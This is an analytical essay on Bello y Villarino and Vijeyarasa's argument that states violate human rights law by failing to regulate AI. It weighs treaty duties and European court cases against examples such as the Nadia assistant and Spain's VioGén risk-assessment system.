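# José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa on whether human rights law obliges states to regulate AI

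## The authors, their question and the law behind it

In *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State* (Nordic Journal of Human Rights, 2022), the legal scholars José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa ask whether having no rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in itself violates international human rights law. They answer that it does. Under that law, states must not violate the rights of people within their jurisdiction, and must also protect those people from violations by others. A government that never uses AI may therefore still be held responsible for what companies and private individuals do with it.

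Most writing on AI and human rights is instead about how AI affects particular rights, such as whether face recognition in the street infringes privacy or whether a bank's lending model discriminates. Answering those questions doesn't settle whether the government has to act, or whether passing a law would be a policy choice or a legal duty. The authors' view also implies that a state could be in breach before anyone had shown that a particular system harmed a particular person.

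Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa start from the Glion Human Rights Dialogue, a gathering of human rights experts that discussed in early 2020 whether governments or businesses should take the lead in containing the risks of digital technology. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous. According to the final report, they broadly agreed that states are responsible for setting the "broad rules", and many thought that governments were neglecting the task. Given this agreement, Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa were surprised that none of the recent academic and policy writing had openly discussed whether existing human rights law already requires those rules.

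Their survey of that writing partly explains the gap. Some scholars treat human rights as an outer boundary on what a system may do, weigh its benefits against its risks, and leave the designers to rework anything too dangerous. Others, more speculatively, ask whether sufficiently autonomous machines should hold rights of their own, which the two authors do not rule out but do not expect soon. A large group between these two proposes methods for fields such as criminal law or the media, usually human rights impact assessments (structured reviews of how a system may affect people's rights), and assumes that these existing tools will be adequate. None of this work focuses mainly on the state's own duty to legislate. The authors also raise harms that may fit no existing right. If employers across the service sector used AI to pick staff whose voices get the best reactions from customers, people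 with duller voices could find many jobs closed to them, and no recognised ground of discrimination obviously covers them.

The claim that nobody had raised the question needs some qualification. The Toronto Declaration of 2018, a statement on equality and machine learning that Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa quote, already held that states have "positive obligations" to protect people against discrimination by private companies, "including through binding laws". The declaration is limited to equality and non-discrimination, and by their account it consists mostly of exhortation. Their 2022 argument seems new in covering all rights and all of AI, and in calling inaction a violation.

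The article reflects each author's other work. Bello y Villarino is a senior research fellow at Sydney Law School and a Spanish diplomat on leave. He mainly studies the regulation of AI risk, and his current fellowship concerns the use of AI against corruption in the public sector, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined a clause in the European Commission's draft that required makers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risks "as far as possible". They argued that the standard was unworkable because it set no point at which makers could stop and did not let them consider cost, and that companies would fudge it. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness, provided that regulators and the people affected had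 a say in what counted as reasonable.

The 2022 article carries over an earlier version of this concern. The authors think cost-benefit analysis may work well enough for comparing a bank's savings with discrimination against its customers. They think it works badly when a system protects one right while undermining another, when a small group suffers most of the harm and everyone else shares the benefit, or when nobody can estimate the risk.

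Vijeyarasa holds the chair in gender and the law at the University of Technology Sydney. She founded the Gender Legislative Index, which uses expert evaluation and machine learning to measure national laws against international standards. Before her academic career she was a women's rights lawyer, and her work included submissions to UN human rights committees. The article's examples all come from women's rights, and its practical proposal relies on the same committees. In their earlier *Modern day slavery?*, Vijeyarasa and Bello y Villarino (2013) criticised two judgments on human trafficking, a field where regional courts were already trying to hold governments to account for failing to act.

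The article came out in May 2022, in a special issue on the future of human rights for the journal's fortieth anniversary. Routledge republished the issue as a book, *Reflections on the Future of Human Rights* (2023). The chapter in the book is the same article, so it describes AI law as of early 2022. The article also reached readers outside law through a summary that Grabina (2023), then a philosophy undergraduate at McGill University, wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

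### How human rights treaties bind states

States take on treaty obligations voluntarily, by ratifying or acceding to a treaty. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank, explains that a state's domestic law must then conform to the treaty. A state can exempt itself from a particular article only by entering a valid reservation to it. According to the United Nations, every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more. The two that matter most for the argument about AI are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant) and the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW).

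Lawyers divide states' human rights duties into three kinds: to respect, protect and fulfil rights. Human Rights Advocacy and the History of International Human Rights Standards, a University of Michigan website, gives the UN human rights office's definitions. A state respects a right by not interfering with it, protects it by guarding individuals and groups against abuses, and fulfils it by taking positive action so that people can enjoy it. A ministry that screens benefit claims with a biased AI model may fail to respect the right to equal treatment. A government that lets private employers screen job applicants in the same way may fail to protect that right. It may fail to fulfil the right if people have it in law but have no practical way to use it.

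Duties to hold back are negative obligations and duties to act are positive ones, in the terms used by RULAC, an online guide to international law. The dispute over AI regulation is about positive obligations. Everyone accepts that states sometimes have to act, but it is less clear when that duty requires them to legislate.

Human rights treaties bind states, so they apply to a private AI company's conduct mainly through the state's duty to protect. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted that duty in General Comment No. 31 (2004). In paragraph 8, reproduced by the Carter Center, the Committee wrote that there "may be circumstances" in which a state violates the Covenant by failing to take "appropriate measures" or exercise due diligence to prevent, investigate, punish or remedy harm caused by private persons. An appropriate measure could be a statute, but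 it could also be an investigation, a court case or a competent regulator using existing powers.

The UN monitors states' human rights records in two ways. Each core treaty has a treaty body, such as the Human Rights Committee or the CEDAW Committee, made up of independent experts who read the reports that governments have to file, question their delegations and publish recommendations. Individuals can also bring complaints to most of these committees if their state has agreed to it. In the Universal Periodic Review, held under the Human Rights Council, governments review the record of each of the 193 UN members every few years, including those that have ratified very few treaties. UNIS Vienna, a UN information service, describes this process as cooperative and state-driven. Neither process can make a parliament pass a law, but reviewers in both can question a government and get its answers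 on record, and Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa want them to ask about AI.

### What counts as AI, and who decides

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa take their working definition of AI from the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act. It covers a broad range of data-related technologies that pursue objectives set by humans and produce outputs (content, predictions, recommendations or decisions) "influencing the environments they interact with". They illustrate it with a machine that learns chess. If the machine only ever plays in a virtual world, without contact with people or other machines, it falls outside the definition, even if it becomes good enough to beat any human. It falls inside once it plays against a person or a person uses it to choose a move.

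The definition depends on whether a system interacts with the world, regardless of the technique it uses. That makes it durable but also very broad. Read literally, it may include fairly ordinary statistical software, so a duty to regulate "AI" in this sense would be larger than it sounds.

The authors argue that AI is different for human rights purposes because people value its outputs in the belief that they are intelligent. They also argue that human rights law grew up around harm done by officials and private persons, whereas an AI system may act with some autonomy, so the state would have to exercise authority over something that perhaps no person controls. The point about autonomy seems overstated for the systems the article discusses, because some agency or company chose to build or deploy each of them, and the law can attach duties to that choice. The point about trust in outputs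 is harder to dismiss, because it applies to systems that make no formal decisions.

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa distinguish between two types of system. In an automated decision-making system, the output takes effect without a human decision. Their example is a system that grants or refuses refugee status based on data about applicants and their countries of origin. A decision support system informs a decision that a human formally makes. In the refugee example, it might guide an official through the steps of the review, supply information about the country of origin, draw on similar applications that other countries have processed, and show media clips about what happens to people like the applicant there. It might also remind the official that someone can belong to several vulnerable groups at once. The purpose would be to make decisions more consistent, so that an applicant's chances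 depend less on which official handles the case.

The distinction between systems that advise officials and systems that decide for them weakens if officials nearly always follow the recommendation. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa report that officials accepted the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing risk in cases of gender-based violence, in around 95% of cases. They ask whether there is real human autonomy where people almost never use their discretion. The question is fair, but the figure alone cannot answer it, because officials who thought hard about every case would also agree with a good system most of the time. To tell deference from independent agreement, we would need to know how often officials accepted wrong recommendations, or what they would have decided without seeing the recommendation first.

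A variation on the refugee example shows the problem without relying on an acceptance rate. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an applicant must have a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The authors imagine software, trained on many hours of recorded interviews, that could measure fear in an applicant's face. They did not think this very realistic when they wrote, but they ask whether a human interviewer could legitimately dismiss the reading. The software would formally only support a decision, but it would in practice supply one of the most important facts in the case, and a law that covered only fully automated decisions would not apply to it.

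### The state that waits

These examples from ordinary administration reflect what the authors worry about most. Eileen Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger, writing in the Journal of Democracy in 2019, suggested that "perhaps the darkest concerns" relate to the misuse of AI by authoritarian regimes. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa reply that these are probably the darkest concerns but not the greatest. They are more troubled by the everyday normalisation of AI, because it will affect the most people in the most countries, and some groups differently from others. For the same reason they decline to discuss Facebook, Twitter or Donald Trump, which they consider unrepresentative of the problem. Their argument is therefore aimed at reasonably law-abiding governments that buy software for their welfare offices and have not thought much about the legal side. A finding that they have under-regulated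 AI might influence such governments, but is unlikely to influence one set on repression.

That second government is roughly the "pondering state", a phrase in the article's title that the authors never define. Judging from what they oppose, it means a state that has not yet decided whether to regulate AI and prefers to "wait and see" in the meantime. A state may wait for considered reasons, for instance because it believes that early rules would hold back a useful technology or that existing law already covers the harms. It may also wait because nobody has examined the question. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, since neither produces a statute, and the authors suspect that the second is common. They doubt that anyone has ever done the analysis needed to show that existing law is ready.

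To show that waiting was the norm, they cite a 2018 scoping exercise of several major economies, including China, Brazil, South Africa, the United States and some EU members. It found that AI and robotics had directly prompted no major changes to legislation bearing on constitutional or human rights in the previous five to ten years. By 2022, the only exceptions they knew of were the EU proposal, which was the only attempt at comprehensive regulation, and a narrower Brazilian bill that was further along.

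In the abstract for a June 2024 seminar at the University of Sydney, Bello y Villarino described "a race to regulate AI" over the previous three years, in places including Brazil, the EU, China and the US. By his account, the race began in about 2021, the year before the article appeared.

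## The argument that failing to regulate AI breaches human rights law

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa do not set out their argument as a list, and its parts appear in different places in the article. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. States must secure human rights against harm by private persons as well as by officials.
2. AI systems put those rights at risk.
3. Nobody has shown that existing law can prevent or remedy the harm.
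4. Protection requires binding rules, and government policy alone is not enough.
5. A state with no such rules is therefore violating human rights law.

The strongest of these claims is that states must protect people from harm by private actors. Under article 2 of the Covenant, states promise to take the legal or other steps needed to put its rights into practice, and to provide an effective remedy when someone violates them. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa read this together with General Comment No. 31 and the work of the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who extends the duty to protect to economic, social and cultural rights, which matters for AI used in welfare offices and hiring.

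Few people would deny that some AI systems endanger some rights. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa give the examples of a virtual assistant for disability services, a police risk-assessment tool and a website that makes pornographic deepfakes. Their claim about existing law is harder to support. They doubt that governments have checked whether their law is ready, but an unchecked law may still be adequate. Their conclusion follows only if the state must prove that its law is good enough, and they never argue that it must. They also give little separate argument for the need for binding rules, beyond asserting that the obligation to protect "requires adequate legislation and goes beyond mere implementation of policies".

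Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa derive a three-part mandate from this. A state has to decide whether, when and how to use AI systems itself, which corresponds to the duty to respect rights. It has to create rules for redressing harm before the harm occurs, or reflect adequately on whether its existing rules can deal with violations that may be unpredictable. And it has to make sure that its legal regime can protect human rights, both by preventing predictable harm to individuals and by upholding those rights as foundations of society. They think this last task is perhaps the most complicated.

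The "or" in the part about redress allows a state to meet that part of a mandate to regulate by thinking carefully about its existing law.

### A duty to regulate or a duty to consider

Suppose a government commissions a thorough review of its discrimination, privacy and liability law, publishes the results, and concludes in good faith that it doesn't need a new statute yet. It has complied with human rights law if that law only requires states to consider regulating AI, but it may be in breach if the law requires them to regulate it.

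In their conclusion, Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa write that a state's failure to establish legally binding norms against AI-related violations is "in itself, a violation". But earlier they describe the main challenge for states as "not substantive but procedural", meaning that states have to ask whether they are ready to protect people and provide remedies. They find a clear mandate for that inquiry in human rights law. They also write that states must consider, "with a broad margin of appreciation", if and when AI risks are understood well enough to need a regulatory response. The margin of appreciation is the latitude a state has in choosing how to meet an obligation. A state with broad latitude over whether and when to regulate can hardly be in breach just because it has not done so yet.

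Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa are more cautious in the abstract than in the conclusion, writing that the absence of adequate regulation "may itself be" a violation. The heading of the final section refers to a "subsidiary obligation to consider", which they offer as an interim step because they accept that some states will not be willing or ready to regulate. They probably see the two duties as a sequence, with regulation as the eventual requirement, but it is unclear when a state that is still considering the matter starts to violate the law.

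Part of the difficulty is what counts as "regulation". Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa follow the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in using the word for control by public bodies through rules, standards or other means. They don't insist on a comprehensive AI act like the EU's, and suggest that an agency that made norms only for fields that needed them could be enough. If general law that already covers AI also counts, the duty to regulate becomes a duty to have adequate law, and a state breaches it only where there is a real gap. This seems more defensible than the claim in their conclusion. It also makes considering whether to regulate a natural first step, since a government has to examine its law to find any gaps.

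### Three alternatives and the case for waiting

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa examine three ways a state might avoid legislating. One is to rely on self-regulation by companies. They accept that voluntary reporting and due diligence can in time give rise to binding law, and Vijeyarasa had co-written an article on such mechanisms in the fashion industry. They reject self-regulation for AI because operators cannot settle the questions about risk on their own, and because the effects on large numbers of people seem unusually profound. The point about operators is convincing where the rights of two groups conflict, since a software company has no authority to decide which group should give way.

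Another alternative is to rely on existing law, particularly liability after harm occurs. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa find this partly reasonable, but when they wrote, they had not seen enough lawsuits that led to adequate compensation or changed how developers built AI systems. They write that most private-sector scandals had gone largely unaddressed. They also object on moral grounds that civil liability puts a price on harm after the event. They want the state to declare what limits human rights place on AI, much as criminal law expresses a society's values.

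Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa acknowledge some successful litigation in the public sector and cite two examples in a footnote. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that a welfare surveillance system violated human rights. In June 2021 an Australian court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement for victims of Robodebt, a government scheme that automated the pursuit of supposed welfare debts.

These two cases present difficulties for both sides. The claimants succeeded without any AI-specific statute, which suggests that existing law can work. But Robodebt's victims obtained their settlement only after the government had pursued them for money, so the law compensated them but did not prevent the harm. In the Dutch case, binding rules were part of the problem, because the court found that the legislation governing the system, known as SyRI, was incompatible with the right to private life.

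The remaining alternative is partnership between governments and companies, which one participant in the Glion dialogue called the "only way to fully safeguard civil and political rights". Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa consider this the most sophisticated of the three alternatives and regard the Toronto Declaration as its best expression. But as they point out, the declaration calls for binding laws, so this form of partnership would still require legislation. They also attach great significance to a statement by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, that AI needs regulation. A company executive's opinion is useful evidence of the politics, but not of what a treaty requires.

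The case for waiting is stronger than the article suggests. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa cite warnings from work on disruptive technologies that early rules can obstruct innovation, and they concede that regulation can delay improvements in human wellbeing. That concession matters in a human rights argument because delaying a medical or accessibility tool also affects people's rights. They don't discuss the best-known account of the timing problem, the "dilemma of control" in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet foresee its harms. Once the harms are plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

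The dilemma gives governments reason to be wary of both detailed early rules and delay. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later. A duty to report serious incidents, or a statute with a fixed review date, would fit that advice better than a detailed code or no rules. Waiting is much easier to defend for harms that nobody can yet describe than for familiar ones, such as bias in hiring systems.

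### What courts have held about missing legislation

The wording of the Covenant is a problem for Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa's argument. States promise "laws or other measures" only "where not already provided for by existing legislative or other measures". Like the "appropriate measures" in General Comment No. 31, these need not be new statutes. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa also write that AI would not be the first case in which a failure to regulate violated the duty to protect. This is correct, and there are judgments they could have cited, but they support it only with two books, Sandra Fredman's *Human Rights Transformed* and *Legislated Rights* by Grégoire Webber and colleagues.

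The closest precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.U. v. Finland* (2008). The Court hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty separate from the Covenant. In March 1999 somebody posted an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with his description, a link to his picture and a nearly correct telephone number. It presented him as looking for an intimate relationship with a boy of his age or older. He found out when a man e-mailed him and offered to meet. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had posted the advertisement, and the Finnish courts could not order it to because the law allowed such orders only for certain offences, which did not include this one.

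Finland argued that internet use was only beginning to grow rapidly at the time, that the boy could seek damages from the site's operator, and that parliament had since fixed the problem. The judges unanimously found a breach of the right to private life and awarded him €3,000. They accepted that neither the police nor the legislator should face an "impossible or disproportionate burden", but found that Finland could have acted, because it was well known by 1999 that criminals could exploit anonymity online. They said it was "the task of the legislator" to provide a framework that reconciled confidentiality with the protection of victims, and that the new law came too late to help the boy.

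Much of this applies to AI. The case involved a new technology, a private wrongdoer and a government that asked for time to update its law. The Court refused to excuse the delay because the risk was already known. A state that had no way of identifying or punishing people who made sexual deepfakes of children would struggle to defend itself today. The judgment gives less support to a general duty to regulate AI. Finland's law had one specific gap, which left one identifiable child unprotected against a grave act, and closing it took a narrow power to order disclosure. Moreover, the gap existed because other binding rules protected confidentiality too strictly.

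*Rantsev v Cyprus and Russia* (2010) supports the paper's argument less than it first appears to. Oksana Rantseva, a Russian woman, went to Cyprus on an "artiste" visa to work in a cabaret. When she left the job, her employer took her to the police, who handed her back to him, and she died soon afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must have a legislative and administrative framework to prohibit and punish human trafficking, and must also regulate businesses that often serve as cover for it. The judges considered Cyprus's existing trafficking statute satisfactory. They found Cyprus in breach because its visa rules made women on artiste visas dependent on cabaret managers, and because of how the police had acted.

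Russia had no specific offence of trafficking at the time. Its government argued that other crimes, such as abduction and unlawful deprivation of liberty, covered the same conduct. Rantseva's father had identified no particular failing in Russian criminal law, and the European Court of Human Rights found that the framework had not failed to protect his daughter. The court did find that Russia had violated its duty to investigate how she was recruited. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a state could comply through its general law without an AI statute. It could also have an excellent AI statute and still be in breach because of its immigration or welfare rules. The judges looked to the complainant to identify a defect in the law, but under the argument that nobody has shown existing law to be adequate, the state would bear that burden.

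In 2013, Vijeyarasa and Bello y Villarino criticised this ruling, arguing that the Court should not have found a breach of the ban on slavery and forced labour. They objected that the judges had equated trafficking with slavery without substantiating it, under a treaty that does not mention trafficking, and that Rantseva's case was not clearly either one. The duty to legislate can still hold even if they were right about these definitions. They thought that Rantseva was the victim of crimes that deserved redress, but rather than stretch a legal category, they recommended more vigorous use of the workplace laws that many countries already had. In 2022 they were much less confident in existing law, perhaps because labour law had long dealt with exploitation, while no body of law had long dealt with AI.

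In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights came closest to recognising a general duty to legislate against a diffuse risk. An association of older Swiss women and four individuals complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court held that a state's "primary duty" in this field is to adopt and apply regulations and measures capable of mitigating climate change, and that these should form part of "a binding regulatory framework at the national level". Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, but its average cut between 2013 and 2020 was around 11%. Voters rejected a revised law in 2021. According to a summary on the website sharing4good, the court found that Switzerland had failed to adopt and implement the necessary domestic regulatory framework.

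The judgment bears on the dispute over latitude because the European Court of Human Rights gave states a reduced margin of appreciation over whether to combat climate change and what goals to set, but a wide one over the means. Applied to AI, this distinction would let Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa keep their broad margin and still insist on some binding framework. But the court's reasons for narrowing the margin do not fully apply to AI. The judges relied on the scientific evidence about climate change and on commitments that states had already accepted, including the Paris Agreement. From these they could derive fairly concrete requirements, such as a carbon budget and intermediate targets. Biased hiring software has no equivalent measure, and states have not promised to reduce it to any agreed level.

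A further obstacle is that the European system does not allow people to sue on behalf of the public at large. In climate cases, an individual has to show a high intensity of exposure to harm and a pressing need for protection, a threshold the Court called "especially high". The four individual applicants did not meet it, and the case succeeded through the association, for which the judges made a special allowance because of the nature of climate change. A claim that the mere absence of AI rules violates everyone's rights would probably fail at this stage. A duty to regulate could still exist, since a state can break a rule that nobody can enforce in court. But the obstacle helps explain why Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa turn to UN reporting, where nobody has to prove that they are a victim.

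The weaker duty, a duty to consider, has better support in the case law than the stronger one. In the environmental cases that the European Court of Human Rights summarised in 2024, governments had to carry out appropriate investigations and studies to predict and evaluate harmful effects in advance, but did not need complete data on every point before deciding. The judges do not determine exactly what a government should have done, but they can ask whether it acted with due diligence and considered the competing interests. This is very nearly a duty to consider, although the judges developed it for pollution and similar hazards. A government that had never asked whether its law could deal with AI would find it hard to claim due diligence.

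These judgments all interpret the European Convention, so they do not bind the Human Rights Committee or states outside the Convention system. For a state such as Australia, they are persuasive at most.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a duty to regulate on different grounds. They focus on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, which they think existing AI laws do not directly address. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat is real, so they rely on the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states this principle for the environment, saying that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the precautionary principle is now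 a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa's argument lacks a reason why uncertainty should count against a state that does nothing. The precautionary principle would supply one, but its legal status is disputed, as Druzin and colleagues make clear. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. Its effect is also disputed. The strong reading requires states to act against plausible serious risks, while the weak reading, which Druzin and colleagues attribute to the international lawyer James Crawford, merely justifies a state that chooses to regulate. Their case needs the strong reading, and they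 find some support for it in the law of the sea and in *Tătar v Romania* (2009), where the European Court invoked precaution against a state that had not seriously assessed certain industrial risks or informed the public.

They go further and suggest that developers should have to prove their systems are safe before selling them, but concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay as reversing the burden of proof.

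The two duties would also require different laws. A government could satisfy Druzin and colleagues by strictly regulating the most powerful models while leaving its welfare software unregulated, or it could write careful rules for welfare and policing and do nothing about extinction. The precautionary principle is harder to apply to the everyday harms that worry Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa, because it covers serious or irreversible damage, and a slightly biased hiring system may not do that much damage until many employers use it.

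### Doubts about human rights law as a basis

Even if one of these duties exists, it may not achieve much. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, thinks that human rights law has advantages over corporate ethics codes but has doubts about what happens in practice. Courts and campaigners have argued for decades over what terms such as equality mean, whereas computer scientists have at least 21 definitions of fairness. Human rights law can also serve as a common framework when states compete over AI, and it provides a way to hold governments and companies to account.

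The most damaging objection is about enforcement. "Beyond an ability to stigmatize, international enforcement is nonexistent", Su writes, though regional systems such as the European one may do better. Strong domestic courts can provide a remedy, as in Arkansas, where a court stopped the state from using an algorithm that had drastically cut care for severely disabled people. People in countries with weak courts have no such option. This is an even bigger problem for the extinction argument, because a state that ignored its duty could endanger everyone else, and stigma might be the only sanction available.

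Su also doubts that human rights law can produce structural change, because litigation tends to focus on individual claims. A person may win a privacy case over police face recognition while the wider trade in personal data continues. The Swiss climate judgment two years later weakens this objection somewhat, because the judges examined a country's whole regulatory framework. Su had already acknowledged that the European Court sometimes requires institutional reform.

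The worry that companies and officials can co-opt human rights procedures for their own purposes applies most directly to the duty to consider. Su describes an assessment that Facebook commissioned of its operations in Myanmar, after UN investigators had concluded that the company played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. The assessors found that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human rights harm, but other researchers later judged that they had missed the most important effects. A ministry could carry out a similarly inadequate review of its AI law, declare itself ready and cite the review against later critics. The European environmental cases offer a partial safeguard, because governments there must give the public access to the conclusions of the relevant studies and let affected people argue their case, but many states outside Europe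 answer to no comparable court.

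## Three AI systems and eight questions for governments

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa focused their three examples on women's rights because gender bias in AI was already fairly widely known, but few people had analysed AI in terms of women's rights law. They also wanted cases in which rights compete, since a system built to help one vulnerable group can harm another. They expect the lessons to apply to other groups.

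### Nadia, an assistant with a woman's voice

Nadia was a virtual assistant that the New Zealand company FaceMe developed for the National Disability Insurance Agency, an Australian government body. The agency wanted it to answer questions from hundreds of thousands of people in 32 languages, in speech or writing, and to learn from the conversations. Cate Blanchett voiced it. Nadia was due to spend 12 months learning, from mid-2017, before its public release. By September 2021 the project had stalled or ended, probably because the government did not want to take the risks.

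Nadia's designer, Marie Johnson, told a parliamentary committee that the idea for Nadia came from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which calls for accessible communication. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa accept that Nadia might have advanced that aim, but they object to its female voice. They argue that assistants like Nadia, Siri and Alexa reinforce a stereotype of women as soothing and serving others, and they ask whether anyone would choose Blanchett's voice for a system giving emergency instructions at a nuclear reactor. The UN human rights office has called gender stereotyping a "pervasive human rights violation".

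The two groups' rights conflict less here than Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa suggest. Disabled people needed an accessible assistant, but it didn't have to sound like a woman, and the agency could presumably have offered a choice of voices. They also concede that each use of Nadia may do little harm and that the harm is hard to quantify. Their concern is the cumulative effect on millions of people, which is plausible, but they don't measure it, and Nadia never reached the public.

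The example supports something like their suggestion of legal guidance on diversity in machines, comparable to gender quotas in public-sector jobs. It gives little support to the claim that a state without AI rules is already violating women's rights. Shelving the project also deprived disabled people of a system they might have used.

### VioGén and the prediction of repeat violence

Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. The system began operating in July 2007, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026). When the police learn of an attack, an officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man's history and any aggravating circumstances. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues, 2021) explains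 that each answer carries a fixed weight, the software adds up the weights, and cut-off points convert the total into a risk level. At that time there were five levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". The level predicted repeat violence of any severity, not murder specifically.

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa call this kind of risk assessment a key part of Spain's relative success against gender-based violence. They report 72 deaths in 2004 and an average of about 50 a year in 2016–2020, as well as a 25% fall in repeat offending according to figures given to the press. Deaths fell by nearly a third, but the comparison starts from a single year, three years before VioGén existed. Spain also passed a major law on gender-based violence in 2004, which created special courts and free legal aid for victims. The figures don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the software.

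Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa acknowledge that VioGén was not an AI system when their article appeared. They describe three stages: human assessment, traditional statistics and an AI version that the Interior Ministry had commissioned from university researchers in 2018. Spain was still using the statistical version. Their broad definition of AI would arguably cover it anyway, because it produces recommendations that affect people. Officials accepted those recommendations in around 95% of cases, so an error in the score could easily lead to the wrong level of protection for a woman.

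Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa write that the AI system, which is not yet in use, was more accurate than the statistical one in tests, "perhaps by 10 or 15 percent", and that 60,000 to 90,000 of the 600,000 women in the database could therefore have had a better risk assessment. The range is 10% to 15% of 600,000. It assumes that a 10% gain in accuracy means a better assessment for one woman in ten, that the test results hold for every case since 2007, and that the new system would not assess other women worse. Most of those cases had also closed. González-Prieto and colleagues count 63,656 active cases at the end of 2020, and 10% to 15% of those is about 6,400 to 9,500.

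The study that the article cites for the improvement doesn't measure it as a share of women. González-Prieto and colleagues trained their model on more than 40,000 reports. They sorted past cases by whether the woman had later suffered no further attacks, one or two, or at least three, and computed a typical profile for each group. The model then assigns a new case to the group whose profile it most resembles. They judged it by a "police protection" score, which adds three numbers between 0 and 1:

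- the share of its "no risk" predictions that were correct
- a combined measure of its errors on low-risk cases
- the share of high-risk cases that it caught

The model scored 1.59 and the existing system 1.18. In a worked example, a mixture of the two improved the score by 13%, but that figure is not a percentage of women.

González-Prieto and colleagues write that a lack of ground truth "prevents any true validation of the model". If the police protect a woman and nothing happens to her, the protection may have worked or she may never have been in danger, and researchers cannot ethically leave a control group unprotected to find out. The evidence is also not fully independent, since one of the researchers worked for the ministry's security secretariat.

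### The killing of Stefany González Escarramán

Stefany González Escarramán asked for a protection order against her husband on 17 September 2016. The Guardia Civil, Spain's militarised police, rated her risk as "not appreciated", the lowest level, and she did not get the order. The next month he stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children. In September 2020 the National Court ordered the state to pay €20,000 to each of her parents and €70,000 to each child, as The Local reported.

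Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa write that the Guardia Civil denied her the order on the basis of VioGén's assessment, but according to Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, a judge refused it. Magro Servet, a judge of Spain's Supreme Court, explains that the police rating did not bind the judge and that the family had not claimed compensation for judicial error. Although the court accepted that the officers had followed the formal rules, it held the state liable because the law required more of them and because recognising the risk would at least have brought her police protection. Magro Servet adds that nobody can know whether this would have saved her.

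Legal writers differ on how much to blame the software. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the compensation as payment for a calculation error, whereas Magro Servet focuses on the officers' conduct.

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa use the case to show that responsibility is unclear when such a system fails. The judgment suggests otherwise, at least for public bodies. Spain's constitution and general administrative law already entitled people to compensation for harm caused by public services, and the court did not need an AI statute to apply them. As with Robodebt, though, the law provided a remedy but did not prevent the harm.

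The authors also ask whether the AI version would have assessed her risk better. There is no way to tell, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that delay is safe. If the newer model was better, some women received worse assessments each year that Spain kept the old one. Governments have to consider that harm when they decide how much testing to require.

### VioGén since 2022

Spain introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024 and a new police protocol on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that some victims would also receive personalised protection plans. As the trade union CCOO explains, the protocol abolished the "not appreciated" rating that González Escarramán received, and the lowest level is now "low". It is unclear whether VioGén 2 uses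 machine learning.

VioGén had 106,992 active cases on 31 October 2026, according to official figures reported by Elia. About 84% were at low risk, and only 20 were at extreme risk. By late November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women that year. Thirteen of the women had previously reported violence, and eight had restraining orders in force when they died. By 1 December at least 50 women had been killed, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). That is no lower than the average for 2016–2020.

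These deaths suggest limits to what a better algorithm could achieve. Most of the women had never reported violence, so the police may have had nothing to assess. For the eight with restraining orders, a court had already recognised a danger, and the failure was probably in enforcing the orders.

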